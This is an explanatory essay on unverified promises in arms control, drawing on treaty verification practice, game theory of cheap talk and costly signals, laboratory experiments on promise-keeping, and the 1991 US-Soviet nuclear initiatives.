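# Unverified Assurances in Arms Control and AI Agreements

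## What an assurance is, and what negotiation and verification add to it

In arms control, rival states limit their weapons or how they build, test and use them. They usually do this by negotiating a treaty, and many modern treaties give the parties some means of checking on one another. A government may also promise to stop testing a weapon or to cap its arsenal when no treaty requires it to and no outsider is allowed to inspect. Companies that build advanced AI systems make similar promises about how they will train and release them.

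In the simplest case, a government announces that it will field no more than 1,000 long-range missiles, but it signs nothing and admits no inspectors. Its rivals must decide whether to plan for 1,000 missiles or for more. If they believe a false promise, they fall behind, and if they disbelieve a true one, they pay for an arms race that neither side wanted.

### Four kinds of assurance

The announcement about the missiles is a unilateral assurance, which is a party's statement that it will act in a certain way when no negotiated agreement obliges it to. *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust* (Bidgood and Revill, 2026), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses the term "unilateral initiatives" for steps that one state, or several together, take to cut or eliminate weapons without necessarily demanding anything in return. Mikhail Gorbachev took such a step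 in July 1985, when he declared that the Soviet Union would conduct no nuclear tests from 6 August until 1 January 1986. He added that the halt would last longer if the United States also refrained. This was a conditional pledge, a promise to keep a limit for as long as another party keeps it too.

A party may also pledge to keep terms that the other side has rejected. Such a pledge can use the numbers and definitions in the existing text. Russia did this when it promised to stay under the limits of New START, the US-Russian treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, after the treaty expired in February 2026. But the other side has no obligation to apply the text or to help settle what it means.

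In a non-participant's assurance, a state or company says that it will follow the rules of a working agreement it has not joined. The agreement may well have an inspectorate with staff and laboratories, but the inspectorate has no standing to check a non-participant. UNIDIR's *Coming to Terms with Security* (2003), a handbook on verification, points out that a treaty's verification system cannot legally verify the compliance of states that have chosen not to join.

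Finally, a third-party assurance is one actor's statement that another actor will comply. An ally might tell a worried neighbour that the missiles will stay under the ceiling, but the ally does not command those missiles. The International Law Commission's *Unilateral Acts of States* (2006), guiding principles from the UN body of jurists that helps codify international law, holds that one state's declaration creates no obligation for another unless the other has clearly accepted it. Without that acceptance, the neighbour has at most a promise from the ally.

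A state's unilateral promise can carry legal weight even when made informally. The Commission, drawing heavily on the International Court of Justice's 1974 judgments about French atmospheric nuclear tests, concluded that a public declaration may bind the state that makes it if the declaration shows a will to be bound and its terms are clear and specific. Heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can commit their states in this way by virtue of their office. If the scope of the promise is in doubt, the narrow reading prevails. In two 1986 cases, one between Nicaragua and the United States and one between Burkina Faso and Mali, the Court found nothing in the declarations before it from which to infer a legal undertaking. Even a binding declaration only entitles other states to demand that the state keep its promise, and they still have to find out whether it does. The Commission's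 principles cover only states, so any legal force a company's pledge has must come from domestic law.

All four kinds are assurances of compliance, which concern what a party builds, holds, tests or deploys. Diplomats use "security assurance" to mean a promise not to attack or not to use a particular weapon. Examples are China's policy of no first use of nuclear weapons and the statements that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council made in April 1995 to reassure states without nuclear weapons. Those states were sceptical, and the International Law Commission remarked that the content of the statements justified their scepticism. The two sorts of promise call for different evidence. Satellites and inspectors can count missiles in peacetime, and an excess shows that a government has broken its promise before any attack. With a promise not to attack, there is much less to count,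 because a government that intends to break it may look no different until it attacks.

### What joining an agreement supplies

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party keeps its obligations, usually under agreed rights of access. It depends on much prior negotiation. States that take part directly in an agreement give one another five things that a bare pledge lacks.

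1. Agreed definitions and counting rules. A ceiling of 1,000 missiles means little until the parties settle whether a missile in storage counts, or one that has no warhead fitted. UNIDIR treats clear definitions as one of the keys to successful verification, because ambiguity weakens confidence and gives a cheat an opening. A government that pledges alone picks its definitions alone, and it can pick them after the event.

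2. Baseline data. Parties commonly declare at the outset what they hold and where they hold it. UNIDIR's example is an agreement to cut troops by 10 per cent a year from a declared 35,000: the other parties can set each later figure against the first, and under some treaties they can send inspectors to see whether the first figure was true. A promise to "cut by a tenth" with no declared baseline starts from an unknown number.

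3. Rights of access. Parties exchange data, give notice of movements and exercises, and admit inspectors. Sometimes they arrange their own weapons for the other side's convenience. START I, the US-Soviet treaty of 1991, required each country to open the roofs of its missile silos on request so that the other's satellites could count what was inside. Access also changes the meaning of a refusal. A treaty party that turns away a compulsory inspection may commit a violation by doing so, and the others may take it as an admission of guilt. A government that has only made a pledge can turn inspectors away every day of the year without breaking anything.

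4. A forum for disputes. For the INF Treaty of 1987, which banned intermediate-range missiles launched from the ground, Washington and Moscow set up a Special Verification Commission. Bodies of this kind meet in private, with technical staff beside the diplomats, and they can sort a misunderstanding from a breach or agree on how to read an unclear clause. They can also deadlock, which leaves the injured party to act on its own.

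5. Rules and notice for leaving. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 obliges a party that wants to withdraw to give three months' notice and to state its reasons, so the others have some time to adjust. Bidgood and Revill list the risk of a sudden, destabilising reversal among the main drawbacks of unilateral measures. The law helps a little here. A state may not revoke a binding declaration arbitrarily, and the tests include how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed. None of those tests sets a period of notice.

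Negotiation, however, is slow and may fail. Each party also has to accept as much intrusion as it demands of the others, which is difficult for a military with secrets unrelated to the treaty. Bidgood and Revill credit unilateral measures with speed and flexibility, and note that states with very different forces can each choose a form of restraint that suits them. If a government needs a result this month, or its rival will not talk, a pledge may be the only realistic option.

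States can also have some of the five without the rest. CNA (2019), an American research organisation, studied how the United States and Russia might manage if their last nuclear treaty lapsed with no successor. They could still swap figures twice a year, announce changes in advance and brief each other on new weapons. CNA judged such arrangements "imperfect substitutes at best". Each country would be less sure of the other's warhead numbers, and planners in both would plan more for the worst case. A state can also take its own steps to prove to outsiders that it has done what it promised, which UNIDIR's *Verification Without a Treaty* calls demonstrative verification.

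### Joining without checks, and checks without joining

Several treaties have no inspectors, so a state can belong to one without being inspected. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 bans the use of chemical and bacteriological weapons, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 bans nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. UNIDIR's survey of the major multilateral treaties lists no dispute settlement procedure, enforcement or special compliance provisions for either. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no verification organisation of its own either. A member of one of these treaties has made a formal promise in an agreed text, which is worth something, but the other members have hardly any more access than the audience for a unilateral assurance.

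Verification can be added long after an agreement is made, and it can take place without a state's consent. The Geneva Protocol was 55 years old when the UN General Assembly began, in 1980, to give it what amounted to a verification mechanism. The Security Council can impose disarmament on a state and send inspectors to enforce it, as it did with Iraq after the Gulf War of 1991. Researchers for Landmine Monitor, a network of non-governmental organisations, report on states' conduct whether or not those states have joined the convention that bans anti-personnel mines. They work mainly from open sources and have no right to enter a depot, so their findings may be incomplete.

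Assessing any assurance requires establishing which of the five items support it and whether anyone can check it. A state's assurance may be supported by most of the five and still be hard to check.

### Two games

How much the missing items matter depends on what the promiser would gain by breaking the promise. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, has two simple models of this situation. In each, two states separately decide whether to restrain themselves or to arm. The first number in each cell is the payoff to the state named on the left, and the second is its rival's. Higher numbers are better.

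The first game is the prisoner's dilemma:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **State arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival holds back, a state gets 5 by arming and 3 by holding back. If the rival arms, the state gets 1 by arming and nothing by holding back. Each state therefore does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by holding back. A pledge changes none of these numbers. Even a state certain that its rival would keep its word would arm, and would gain more by doing so than if the rival armed. According to Slantchev's 2006 review of *Trust and Mistrust in International Relations*, a book by the political scientist Andrew Kydd, analysts usually assume that states are in this predicament. They then have to explain cooperation by something that outweighs the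 short-term gain from cheating, such as a rival that cooperates only as long as the other state does, or institutions that help with monitoring and enforcement.

The other model is the assurance game, also called a stag hunt. The version here comes from the economist Robert Aumann, and Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, used it in laboratory experiments:

| | Rival restrains itself | Rival arms |
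|---|---|---|
| **State restrains itself** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **State arms** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Now the best reply to restraint is restraint, since it yields 9 and cheating yields 8. If both states hold back, neither has a reason to stop, so no outside power has to threaten them. This makes the assurance game easier to solve than the prisoner's dilemma. The obstacle is each state's doubt about the other, which good enough evidence can remove. In the prisoner's dilemma, evidence alone cannot secure restraint, because somebody also has to make cheating unprofitable.

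The easier problem is still hard because mutual arming is also stable, and arming is the safe choice. A state that arms gets at least 7, while a state that restrains itself gets nothing if its rival arms. If *p* is the probability that the rival will hold back, restraint is worth 9*p* on average and arming is worth 8*p* + 7(1 − *p*), or 7 + *p*. Restraint is therefore better only when *p* is greater than 7/8.

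In practice, a state does not know which game its rival is playing. A trustworthy type would keep restraint if the other party did, so it has the payoffs of the assurance game. An exploiting type would use the other party's restraint to get ahead, so it has the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Both will say they intend to comply. Refusing inspectors does not reliably distinguish them either, because UNIDIR observes that effective verification may deter states that fear the intrusion as well as states that plan to cheat.

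With the payoffs above, an exploiting type always arms. A trustworthy state should arm too if it puts the chance that it faces an exploiting type at more than one in eight, even if it is sure that every trustworthy rival would hold back. Two governments that would both have kept the limit can therefore end up in an arms race because they suspect each other. For such governments, verification is valuable more as a way to show that they are complying than as a way to catch cheats. UNIDIR counts this demonstration of compliance among verification's main functions, alongside detection and deterrence.

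The 7/8 threshold depends on how badly a state suffers when it trusts the wrong rival. Charness also tested a version in which the state that restrains itself alone gets 5 instead of nothing on the same scale, which lowers the confidence it needs to two thirds. Early warning has the same effect in arms control, because a state that learns of a violation within weeks can respond before the gap grows dangerous and so can trust a rival despite real doubts. UNIDIR's test of adequate verification fits this logic. The system doesn't need to catch every violation, but it needs a reasonable chance of detecting a militarily significant one in time for the other parties to act.

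## When a promise alone should change the listener's mind

A government deciding whether to restrain itself must estimate how likely its rival is to do the same. Often the only new evidence is the rival's promise. Economists call such a promise cheap talk because the rival gives up nothing by making it, it binds nobody, and the listener cannot check it when it arrives. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with verifiable information, which a speaker can withhold but cannot lie about.

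A sensible listener may take cheap talk seriously. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, call the opposite view a verbal confusion. The speaker loses nothing by sending the message itself, but the listener acts on it, and a misled listener may act in a way that hurts the speaker too. In that case the speaker has a selfish reason to be honest.

Their example is Sally, a job applicant who knows whether her ability is high or low. The firm doesn't know and considers the two equally likely. Suppose Sally would be bored in the undemanding job if her ability is high and miserable in the demanding one if it is low. She will then tell the truth, and the firm can believe her. Now suppose the demanding job pays better and nobody can monitor her work. She wants it whatever her ability, so she claims high ability in either case and the firm learns nothing.

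Even in the first case, the firm could ignore everything Sally says, and Sally could talk at random because she knows this. Neither would gain by changing strategy alone. Game theorists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd when the two sides share a language and the speaker has no reason to lie. In their account, listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

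### Partly shared interests

Rivals usually share some interests but not others. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much a speaker can convey in such a case. In their model, the speaker knows a number, and the listener acts on a belief about it. In equilibrium, the speaker reveals only which of several ranges the number lies in.

For example, a government might have anywhere from 0 to 1,000 missiles, with every number equally likely as far as its rival knows. The rival arms to match its best guess. The government would like that guess to be 100 too low, which would slow the rival's building without tempting it to attack. An exact figure is useless to the rival because the government would subtract 100 if the rival took figures at face value, 200 if the rival added 100 back, and so on.

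A vaguer statement can work. Let the government say only "few" or "many", and let *a* be the number at which it switches from one to the other. On hearing "few", the rival guesses the middle of the lower range, *a*/2. On hearing "many", it guesses (*a* + 1,000)/2. A government with exactly *a* missiles must be indifferent between the two words, so the guess it wants, *a* − 100, has to lie halfway between them:

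*a* − 100 = ½ [*a*/2 + (*a* + 1,000)/2]

The solution is *a* = 700. A government with 800 missiles would like its rival to guess 700. If it truthfully says "many", the rival guesses 850. Its only possible lie is "few", which would lead the rival to guess 350. That is further from 700 than 850 is, so the government says "many".

"Few" is the reassuring answer, but it is less informative than "many" because it covers everything up to 700, while "many" covers only the top 300. The more the government wants to mislead, the wider the range "few" covers. Once it wants the rival's guess to be 250 too low, the switching point reaches 1,000, so every government says "few" and the rival learns nothing. Crawford and Sobel proved more generally that talk can be more informative when the two sides' preferences are more alike.

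*On the Empirical Content of Cheap-Talk Signaling* (Backus, Blake and Tadelis, 2019) found evidence of informative cheap talk in millions of online bargaining exchanges. Items listed at multiples of $100 drew offers 8 to 12 per cent lower but were 15 to 25 per cent more likely to sell. A seller in no hurry had good reason to avoid round numbers, so buyers could infer that a seller who used one probably wanted a quick sale.

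### Promises about future conduct

A speaker already knows its missile count, but it can still change its mind about an action it has promised. Farrell and Rabin judge promises by two properties. A promise is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if a speaker who expects to be believed does best by keeping it. When two friends want to eat together and one names a restaurant, the message has both properties.

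In the prisoner's dilemma, a promise of restraint alone should not change the listener's mind. A speaker that plans to arm has reason to make the same promise, because it still wants the other side to hold back. The speaker also does better by arming, whether or not the listener believes the promise.

In the assurance game, the promise is self-committing, but it doesn't show whether the speaker plans to keep it. With the payoffs given earlier, a speaker who expects the listener to hold back gets 9 by keeping its word and 8 by breaking it. But a speaker who has already decided to arm gets 8 if the listener holds back and 7 if the listener arms, so it makes the same promise to convince the listener of its restraint.

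Robert Aumann concluded in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that an agreement on mutual restraint "conveys no information about what the players will do". The listener already knew that the speaker wanted the listener to hold back, and learns nothing more from the promise. The argument holds even between two governments that know each other to be trustworthy types, since mutual arming is stable for them too.

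Joseph Farrell knew Aumann's argument before it appeared in print, and in 1988 he replied that its force depends on when the speaker decides what to do. He found the criticism compelling if the speaker chooses a move before speaking, but thought matters "rather unclear" if it speaks first. A speaker who is still undecided may expect the listener to believe the promise, in which case its best move is to keep it. A listener who follows this reasoning has grounds to believe the promise, as the speaker expected. Charness observed that both views are internally consistent. Farrell and Rabin accepted that Aumann's logic had force but suspected that talk would still do a good deal to bring about cooperation.

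Farrell and Rabin also discuss an offer similar to the conditional pledge. Two firms compete period after period, and one tells the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine", on the understanding that it will return to full production if the other cheats. If both firms care enough about the future, the offer is self-committing. But a firm that plans to cheat would also want to make it, because the rival's cut brings one period of extra profit. They note that the offer would become self-signalling if the collapse of the deal left the cheat sufficiently worse off than if nobody had tried to cooperate. Similarly, a government that plans to cheat on a missile pledge has less reason to make one if discovery would bring on a worse arms race than the one already under way.

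### How far a promise should move a belief

A listener who is unsure of the speaker's type can work out what the promise is worth. Suppose it starts with a 60 per cent belief that the speaker is trustworthy, and suppose that a trustworthy speaker always makes the promise and always keeps it. An exploiting speaker makes the promise with probability *q* and never keeps it. By Bayes's rule, which gives the correct way to revise a probability on new evidence, the listener's belief after hearing the promise should be

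0.6 / (0.6 + 0.4*q*)

The listener should restrain itself only if that figure exceeds the threshold worked out earlier, which is 7/8 (87.5 per cent), or two thirds in the milder version of the game.

| How often exploiting types make the promise | Belief after the promise | Enough for 7/8? | Enough for 2/3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 60% | No | No |
| Half the time | 75% | No | Yes |
| One time in five | 88% | Yes | Yes |
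| Never | 100% | Yes | Yes |

If trustworthy and exploiting types would both make the promise, it should not change the listener's belief. If exploiting types make it half as often as trustworthy ones, the listener's belief that the speaker is trustworthy rises to 75 per cent, which is enough to change its decision in the milder game but not in the harsher one. The harsher game requires a belief of 7/8, so exploiting types would have to make the promise only about a fifth as often as trustworthy ones.

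The payoffs give exploiting speakers no reason to withhold a promise. With prisoner's dilemma payoffs, an exploiting speaker gets 5 if the listener believes the promise and 1 if the listener arms. Any difference in how often the two types of speaker promise must come from something else, such as a leader's fear of being held to account at home for breaking a promise. A promise backed by that fear is already partly a costly signal. Repeating a promise does not by itself make it more credible. If every exploiting speaker who promised on Monday would promise again on Tuesday, the listener's estimate should stay at 75 per cent.

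A listener may learn more from a refusal to promise than from a promise. On the same assumptions, only a speaker that would exploit the listener ever refuses, so a refusal identifies the speaker as exploitative. Asking for an assurance can therefore help the listener even if it would not rely on the answer "yes".

### What players did in the laboratory

Charness tested Aumann's argument on 252 people in Barcelona, nearly all of them undergraduates, who earned about $10 each. In the main sessions, one member of each anonymous pair marked a slip of paper to show which move they intended to make. The other read it, and then both chose. They played ten rounds, with a randomly drawn partner each time. Senders promised the cooperative move 315 times, in 95 per cent of their messages, and both players made it after 282 of those promises. Without messages, players chose it only 35 per cent of the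 time.

In the version with the 7/8 threshold, senders kept 79 of their 89 promises, or 88.8 per cent. This was a little over one percentage point above the threshold, so listeners who relied on the promise were right to do so.

Charness then had senders commit to a move before writing the message, and made sure receivers knew it. Senders still promised cooperation 82 per cent of the time, but only 57 per cent of these promises were true. Two of the six groups cooperated almost throughout, two soon settled on the safe move, and two were still divided after ten rounds. Farrell's point about timing seems to hold in practice. This is awkward for arms control, because a government that announces how many missiles it has, or that has secretly decided to build more, speaks after making its choice.

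Students in Manchester behaved much more as Aumann expected. In *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997) had 160 of them play ten rounds on computers, with a new partner each round. In half the sessions, both players announced their intentions simultaneously before choosing. The experiment compared two games. In the first, the safe move earned 800 points whatever the partner did, so a player who meant to play safe had nothing to gain by lying. In the second, it earned 900 if the partner cooperated and 700 if not, so a successful lie was worth 200 points. The threshold in the second game is again 7/8.

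Players promised cooperation about equally often in the two games. When both promised it, both kept their word 137 times out of 148 in the first game and 32 times out of 130 in the second. Individual players kept these mutual promises about half the time in the second game, so the most profitable course was to promise cooperation and then play safe. The messages still raised joint cooperation from 5.5 per cent of pairings to 18.5 per cent.

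Clark and colleagues also tried a game in which a player who meant to play safe wanted the partner to play safe too, and so had every reason to be honest. Only 48.5 per cent of announcements in this game were for cooperation, and many players used their credible messages to agree on the safe outcome. Honest talk between governments could likewise lead both to arm.

Payoffs don't explain the difference between the two cities, because Charness ran the second Manchester game in Barcelona and both players cooperated in 101 of 120 pairings. His messages went one way and on paper, while the Manchester players typed theirs simultaneously, and the two groups of students may have held different beliefs about their fellow students. He reached no firm conclusion about the cause. In the same game, people kept a promise of restraint nearly nine times in ten in one laboratory and about half the time in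 the other. The listener's threshold lies between those rates, so neither rate can simply be applied to a particular government.

### Promises that it pays to break

In an assurance game, keeping a promise is profitable if the other side believes it. *Promises and Partnership* (Charness and Dufwenberg, 2006) studied a game in which breaking a promise always paid more. In the experiment, held at the University of California, Santa Barbara, player A could stay out, which gave both players $5, or trust player B. If A trusted B, B could either take $14 and leave A with nothing, or take $10 and roll a die that gave A $12 five times in six and nothing otherwise. If A got nothing, A could not tell whether B had taken the $14 or rolled and been unlucky, much as a government with poor intelligence may not be able to tell a violation from an accident.

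A purely selfish B would never roll, but 20 of 45 Bs rolled when there were no messages. When B could first write A a note in his or her own words, 28 of 42 rolled. In a version where staying out paid each player $7, the share of Bs who rolled rose from 25 per cent without notes to 49 per cent with them. Notes from A to B, whose conduct was in doubt, made no difference.

Across the two versions with notes from B, 38 of the 48 Bs who promised to roll did so, against 14 of the 43 who made no promise. This fits the earlier arithmetic. Those who kept the money had promised roughly a third as often as those who rolled, and a promise raised the chance of rolling from about 57 per cent to 79 per cent. For trust to pay, A needed a 50 per cent chance that B would roll in the $5 version and a 70 per cent chance in the $7 version. The promise was therefore worth acting on, though it would not have been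 enough if A had needed a chance of 7/8.

*Why Do People Keep Their Promises?* (Vanberg 2008) cites many experiments in which communication, especially promises, raised cooperation, along with David Sally's 1995 meta-analysis of studies from 1958 to 1992.

Charness and Dufwenberg explain their results by guilt aversion, a dislike of letting others down. In their model, B's guilt grows with how much B thinks A expected to receive. Let *t* be B's estimate of the probability A assigns to a roll, and let *g* be B's sensitivity to guilt. Taking the $14 is then worth 14 − 10*gt* to B, so B prefers to roll when *gt* is more than 0.4. A promise works by raising *t*. If it raises *t* from 0.5 to 0.8, the sensitivity above which B will roll falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

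Vanberg asked whether people are instead attached to their own word. He had 192 students in Jena chat in pairs before a draw decided who would choose whether to roll a die. He then gave half of the choosers a new partner. Choosers knew of the switch and could read the new partner's earlier chat, but the partners did not know whether they had been switched. Partners who had received a promise therefore expected about as much whether it came from the chooser or from somebody else.

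Choosers who had made a promise and stayed with the same partner rolled in 73 per cent of cases. Those who had made a promise but were given a new partner, to whom someone else had made a promise, rolled in 54 per cent. This was about the same as the 52 per cent among choosers who stayed with their partner but had promised nothing. The partners' expectations hardly differed, so Vanberg concluded that people care about keeping their own word for its own sake.

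Fear of the experimenter's opinion does not seem to be the reason either. *Comment on "Promises and Partnership"* reports a double-blind rerun of the Santa Barbara game, with results statistically indistinguishable from the originals. The wording of the message matters more. In *Broken Promises*, Charness and Dufwenberg (2008) replaced the free-form notes with a bare promise that B could send or withhold, and players behaved much as they did without messages. Those results mostly favoured guilt aversion over a plain dislike of lying, so the motive remains uncertain.

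### From students to governments

The players in these experiments were mostly students, and the sums were small. A player B who rolled gave up $4. A government that keeps its word might give up a decisive military lead, and there is little reason to think that a leader's discomfort at lying grows in proportion to the stakes. Charness and Dufwenberg point out that poker players feel no guilt about deceiving one another, because nobody expects the truth. Rivals who have long expected deception from each other may feel none either.

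The person who gives a state's promise is often not the person who has to keep it. A president may make a promise that a weapons laboratory, a general staff or the next president has to carry out. The closest laboratory parallel is Vanberg's switched choosers. Another person's promise had no detectable effect on their choices, even though they knew that their partner was relying on it. Governments also tend to give assurances in stock diplomatic phrases, which are more like the bare promise of 2008 than a personal note.

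Reputation, however, may make governments' promises more credible than those in the experiments. The experimenters kept players anonymous and had them play once or with changing partners, so breaking a promise had no later consequences, whereas governments deal with each other repeatedly. Charness warned against assuming that laboratory behaviour is completely general, but he thought reputation might make coordination easier outside the laboratory.

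The hardest part of applying these results to governments is that the students could see each other's payoffs before weighing a promise, whereas a government cannot see its rival's in the same way. That knowledge mattered a great deal. Besides the assurance game, Charness ran a prisoner's dilemma in which senders promised to cooperate 79 per cent of the time. They kept seven of those 71 promises, compared with 94 per cent in the assurance games, and receivers rarely relied on them.

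## How costs and sacrifices make an assurance believable

An exploiting state has no reason to withhold a promise that requires no sacrifice, so its rival learns little from hearing one. The rival learns more when the promise comes with a sacrifice or risk that an exploiting state would refuse. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) divides leaders' costly signals into two kinds. Leaders sink costs when they spend money upfront that they cannot recover, for example by mobilising troops. They tie their hands when they make a commitment that they would suffer for breaking later, typically because voters or political opponents at home would punish them. Fearon calls this punishment audience costs.

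Leaders can back a promise of restraint by sinking costs or by tying their hands. A government sinks costs when it cuts up its bombers, and a president ties hands by campaigning for re-election on a missile ceiling. In Fearon's models, leaders never bluff with either method, and on average they do better by tying hands, even though tying hands makes war more likely. Quek's *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* later added instalment costs, which fall due over time, and reducible costs, which the signaller can partly win back. In Quek's experiments, all four methods could make a signal more credible when the costs were high, and reducible costs could do so even when they were low.

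### What a sacrifice has to cost

Suppose a rival will arm unless it sees a sacrifice, and will hold back if it sees one. With the payoffs used earlier, a trustworthy state gets 7 if it makes no sacrifice, because both sides arm. If it makes one, it gets 9 minus the cost. It will therefore pay anything up to 2. An exploiting state gets 1 without the sacrifice and 5 with it, because it arms while its rival holds back, so it will pay anything up to 4. If both sets of payoffs are in the same units, only trustworthy states will make the sacrifice when

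cost to a trustworthy state < 2, and cost to an exploiting state > 4

The rival can then safely respond to the assurance. Game theorists call this outcome a separating equilibrium because the two types behave differently and so reveal which type they are.

An expense that is the same for both types of state can't meet both conditions. If it costs 1, both types will pay it and the rival learns nothing. If it costs 3, only exploiting states will find it worthwhile, so a rival that takes the spending as a sign of good faith would trust the wrong states. Heavy spending on a peace initiative therefore doesn't prove good faith.

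Giving up weapons that are useful mainly for attack can work better. Suppose this lowers a trustworthy state's payoff by 1, since it never meant to invade, and an exploiting state's payoff by 5, since it did. The trustworthy state ends with 8, better than 7, while the exploiting state ends with 0, worse than the 1 it would get from an ordinary arms race. Passing up an easy chance to expand, or spending on defences instead of attack forces, can distinguish trustworthy states from exploiting ones for the same reason.

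A suspicious rival makes such sacrifices less attractive. If a trustworthy state expects its sacrifice to win restraint only half the time, and can still arm when the sacrifice fails, its average gain drops from 2 to 1. A sacrifice that reduces its payoff by 1 is no longer worth making, so the rival never sees the evidence that might have reassured it.

### Starting with something small

A state may need its attack weapons for defence, or have none to spare. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, proposed a theory in which states reassure each other by taking risks for cooperation. In the version in his 2005 book, two states interact twice. Each chooses whether to hold back or arm when the stakes are low, sees what the other did, and then chooses again when the stakes are higher. A state that wants to exploit the other but holds back the first time gives up an immediate gain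 in the hope of a larger one later.

*Signaling Under the Security Dilemma* (Yoder and Haynes 2020) gives this game simple payoffs. For both types of player, mutual arming is worth 0 and holding back alone is worth −1. A trustworthy player gets 2 from mutual restraint and 1 from arming alone, while an exploiting player gets 1 from mutual restraint and 2 from arming alone. Let *t* be the chance that the other player is trustworthy, and let the first round's stakes be *s* times the second's.

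Suppose that trustworthy players hold back in the first round and exploiting players don't. An exploiting player who arms at once gets 2*st* on average and nothing afterwards. If it pretends to be trustworthy, it gets *s*(2*t* − 1) in the first round and 2*t* in the second. Pretending doesn't pay when

*s* > 2*t*

A trustworthy player who holds back gets *s*(3*t* − 1) and then 2*t*. If it arms, it gets *st* and then nothing, because the other player now takes it for an exploiter. Holding back pays when

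*s*(1 − 2*t*) < 2*t*

| Chance that the other player is trustworthy | Smallest first-round stakes that separate the types | Largest |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.20 of the second round | 0.25 |
| 20% | 0.40 | 0.67 |
| 33% | 0.67 | 2 |
| 50% | 1 | No limit |

Kydd concluded that trustworthy states can always find a suitable first step, however little they trust each other. The table is consistent with this, but the range of suitable first steps becomes very narrow when trust is low. When trust is at 10 per cent, the first round has to be worth between 20 and 25 per cent of the second, and governments can hardly measure a rival's stakes that precisely.

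Kydd's conclusion also depends on trustworthy and untrustworthy states losing equally when a rival exploits them. In his article, reassurance is possible if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for cooperation. In the two games used earlier, they may well be less willing, because a trustworthy state drops from 7 to 0 if it holds back alone, while an untrustworthy one drops only from 1 to 0. With those payoffs, the same calculation gives no workable first step until trust reaches about 76 per cent. Below that level, a trustworthy state would need to make a sacrifice that would hurt an untrustworthy state more, such as giving up attack forces.

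Yoder and Haynes tested the game on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all of them undergraduates. They told each player their own type and the odds that the other player was trustworthy (one in three, one in two or two in three). Trustworthy players made fewer than 60 per cent of the cooperative first moves at the lowest stakes and nearly 85 per cent at the highest. Exploiters were more willing to pretend to be trustworthy when the stakes were low, but high stakes also discouraged trustworthy players from cooperating. Pairs of trustworthy players therefore cooperated most often in the second round after middling stakes in the first, as Kydd's theory predicts.

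However, the players cooperated far less than the theory predicts. When the chance of having a trustworthy partner was one in three, pairs of trustworthy players failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 per cent of the time, even after a first round with moderate stakes. Yoder and Haynes had chosen conditions to favour cooperation. They took the result as partial support for offensive realists, scholars who think states must always assume the worst about one another.

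People also differ in how they read the same signal. In survey experiments on Americans' views of the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, *The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2020) found that the people who needed reassurance least were the most likely to update their beliefs, and that costly signals pushed hawks and doves further apart. Bayes's rule can imply the reverse. If exploiting states make a sacrifice a fifth as often as trustworthy ones, seeing it should raise a dove's trust from 60 to 88 per cent and a hawk's from 30 to 68 per cent, so the hawk should change more. Officials with access to intelligence may judge differently from the public, but a government planning a sacrifice should still know who in the rival capital will interpret it.

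### Steps that invite a reply

In the early 1960s, the American psychologist Charles Osgood proposed a programme of reassurance called GRIT, short for graduated and reciprocated initiatives in tension reduction. One side announces a modest step in advance, explains that it wants to lower tension, and invites the other side to reply with a step of its own choosing. It takes the step on schedule even if no reply comes, and in a form the other side can check. More steps follow, and they get larger if the other side reciprocates. Throughout, the initiator keeps enough force to deter an attack and responds firmly if the other side tries to take advantage.

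This makes sense largely because small losses add up. If a trustworthy state loses 0.2 at each of five steps and an exploiting state loses 1, their total losses are 1 and 5, the same as in the single sacrifice described above. A trustworthy state that meets hostility can stop early, having lost little. But the rival should hold back its large concessions until late in the sequence, because an exploiting state that wins full restraint after two steps gains 4 after losing only 2.

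Bidgood and Revill similarly advise states considering unilateral measures today to choose steps that are hard to reverse and involve enough sacrifice to show a genuine interest in disarmament. They also advise these states to demonstrate publicly that they have carried out the steps, whether or not their rivals reciprocate or believe them.

### The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives

The largest trial of announced unilateral steps began on 27 September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush said on live television that he would cut US nuclear forces without waiting for a treaty. He focused on tactical nuclear weapons, which are shells, mines, bombs and short-range missiles intended for use on or near a battlefield. He said the United States would act whether or not Moscow did the same, and he listed the measures he hoped Moscow would take in return. Mikhail Gorbachev answered on Soviet television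 on 5 October.

| | Bush, 27 September | Gorbachev, 5 October |
|---|---|---|
| Tactical weapons on land | Eliminate all ground-launched weapons | Eliminate artillery shells, mines and warheads for tactical missiles; store air-defence warheads and eliminate some |
| Tactical weapons at sea | Withdraw those on surface ships, attack submarines and land-based naval aircraft; destroy many and store the rest | Withdraw the same classes; store them and eliminate some |
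| Long-range forces | Take bombers off alert, and missiles already due for removal under START | Take bombers and 503 missiles off alert |
| New weapons | Cancel two mobile missile programmes and a new short-range missile for aircraft | Stop work on a small mobile missile and a short-range missile for bombers |

Gorbachev also promised to cut long-range warheads to 5,000, below the 6,000 that START allowed, and to stop nuclear tests for a year. In a second exchange in January 1992, Bush ended production of the B-2 bomber, the Peacekeeper missile and new warheads for submarine missiles. The next day Boris Yeltsin, president of newly independent Russia, ended production of existing types of long-range nuclear cruise missiles launched from aircraft and ships.

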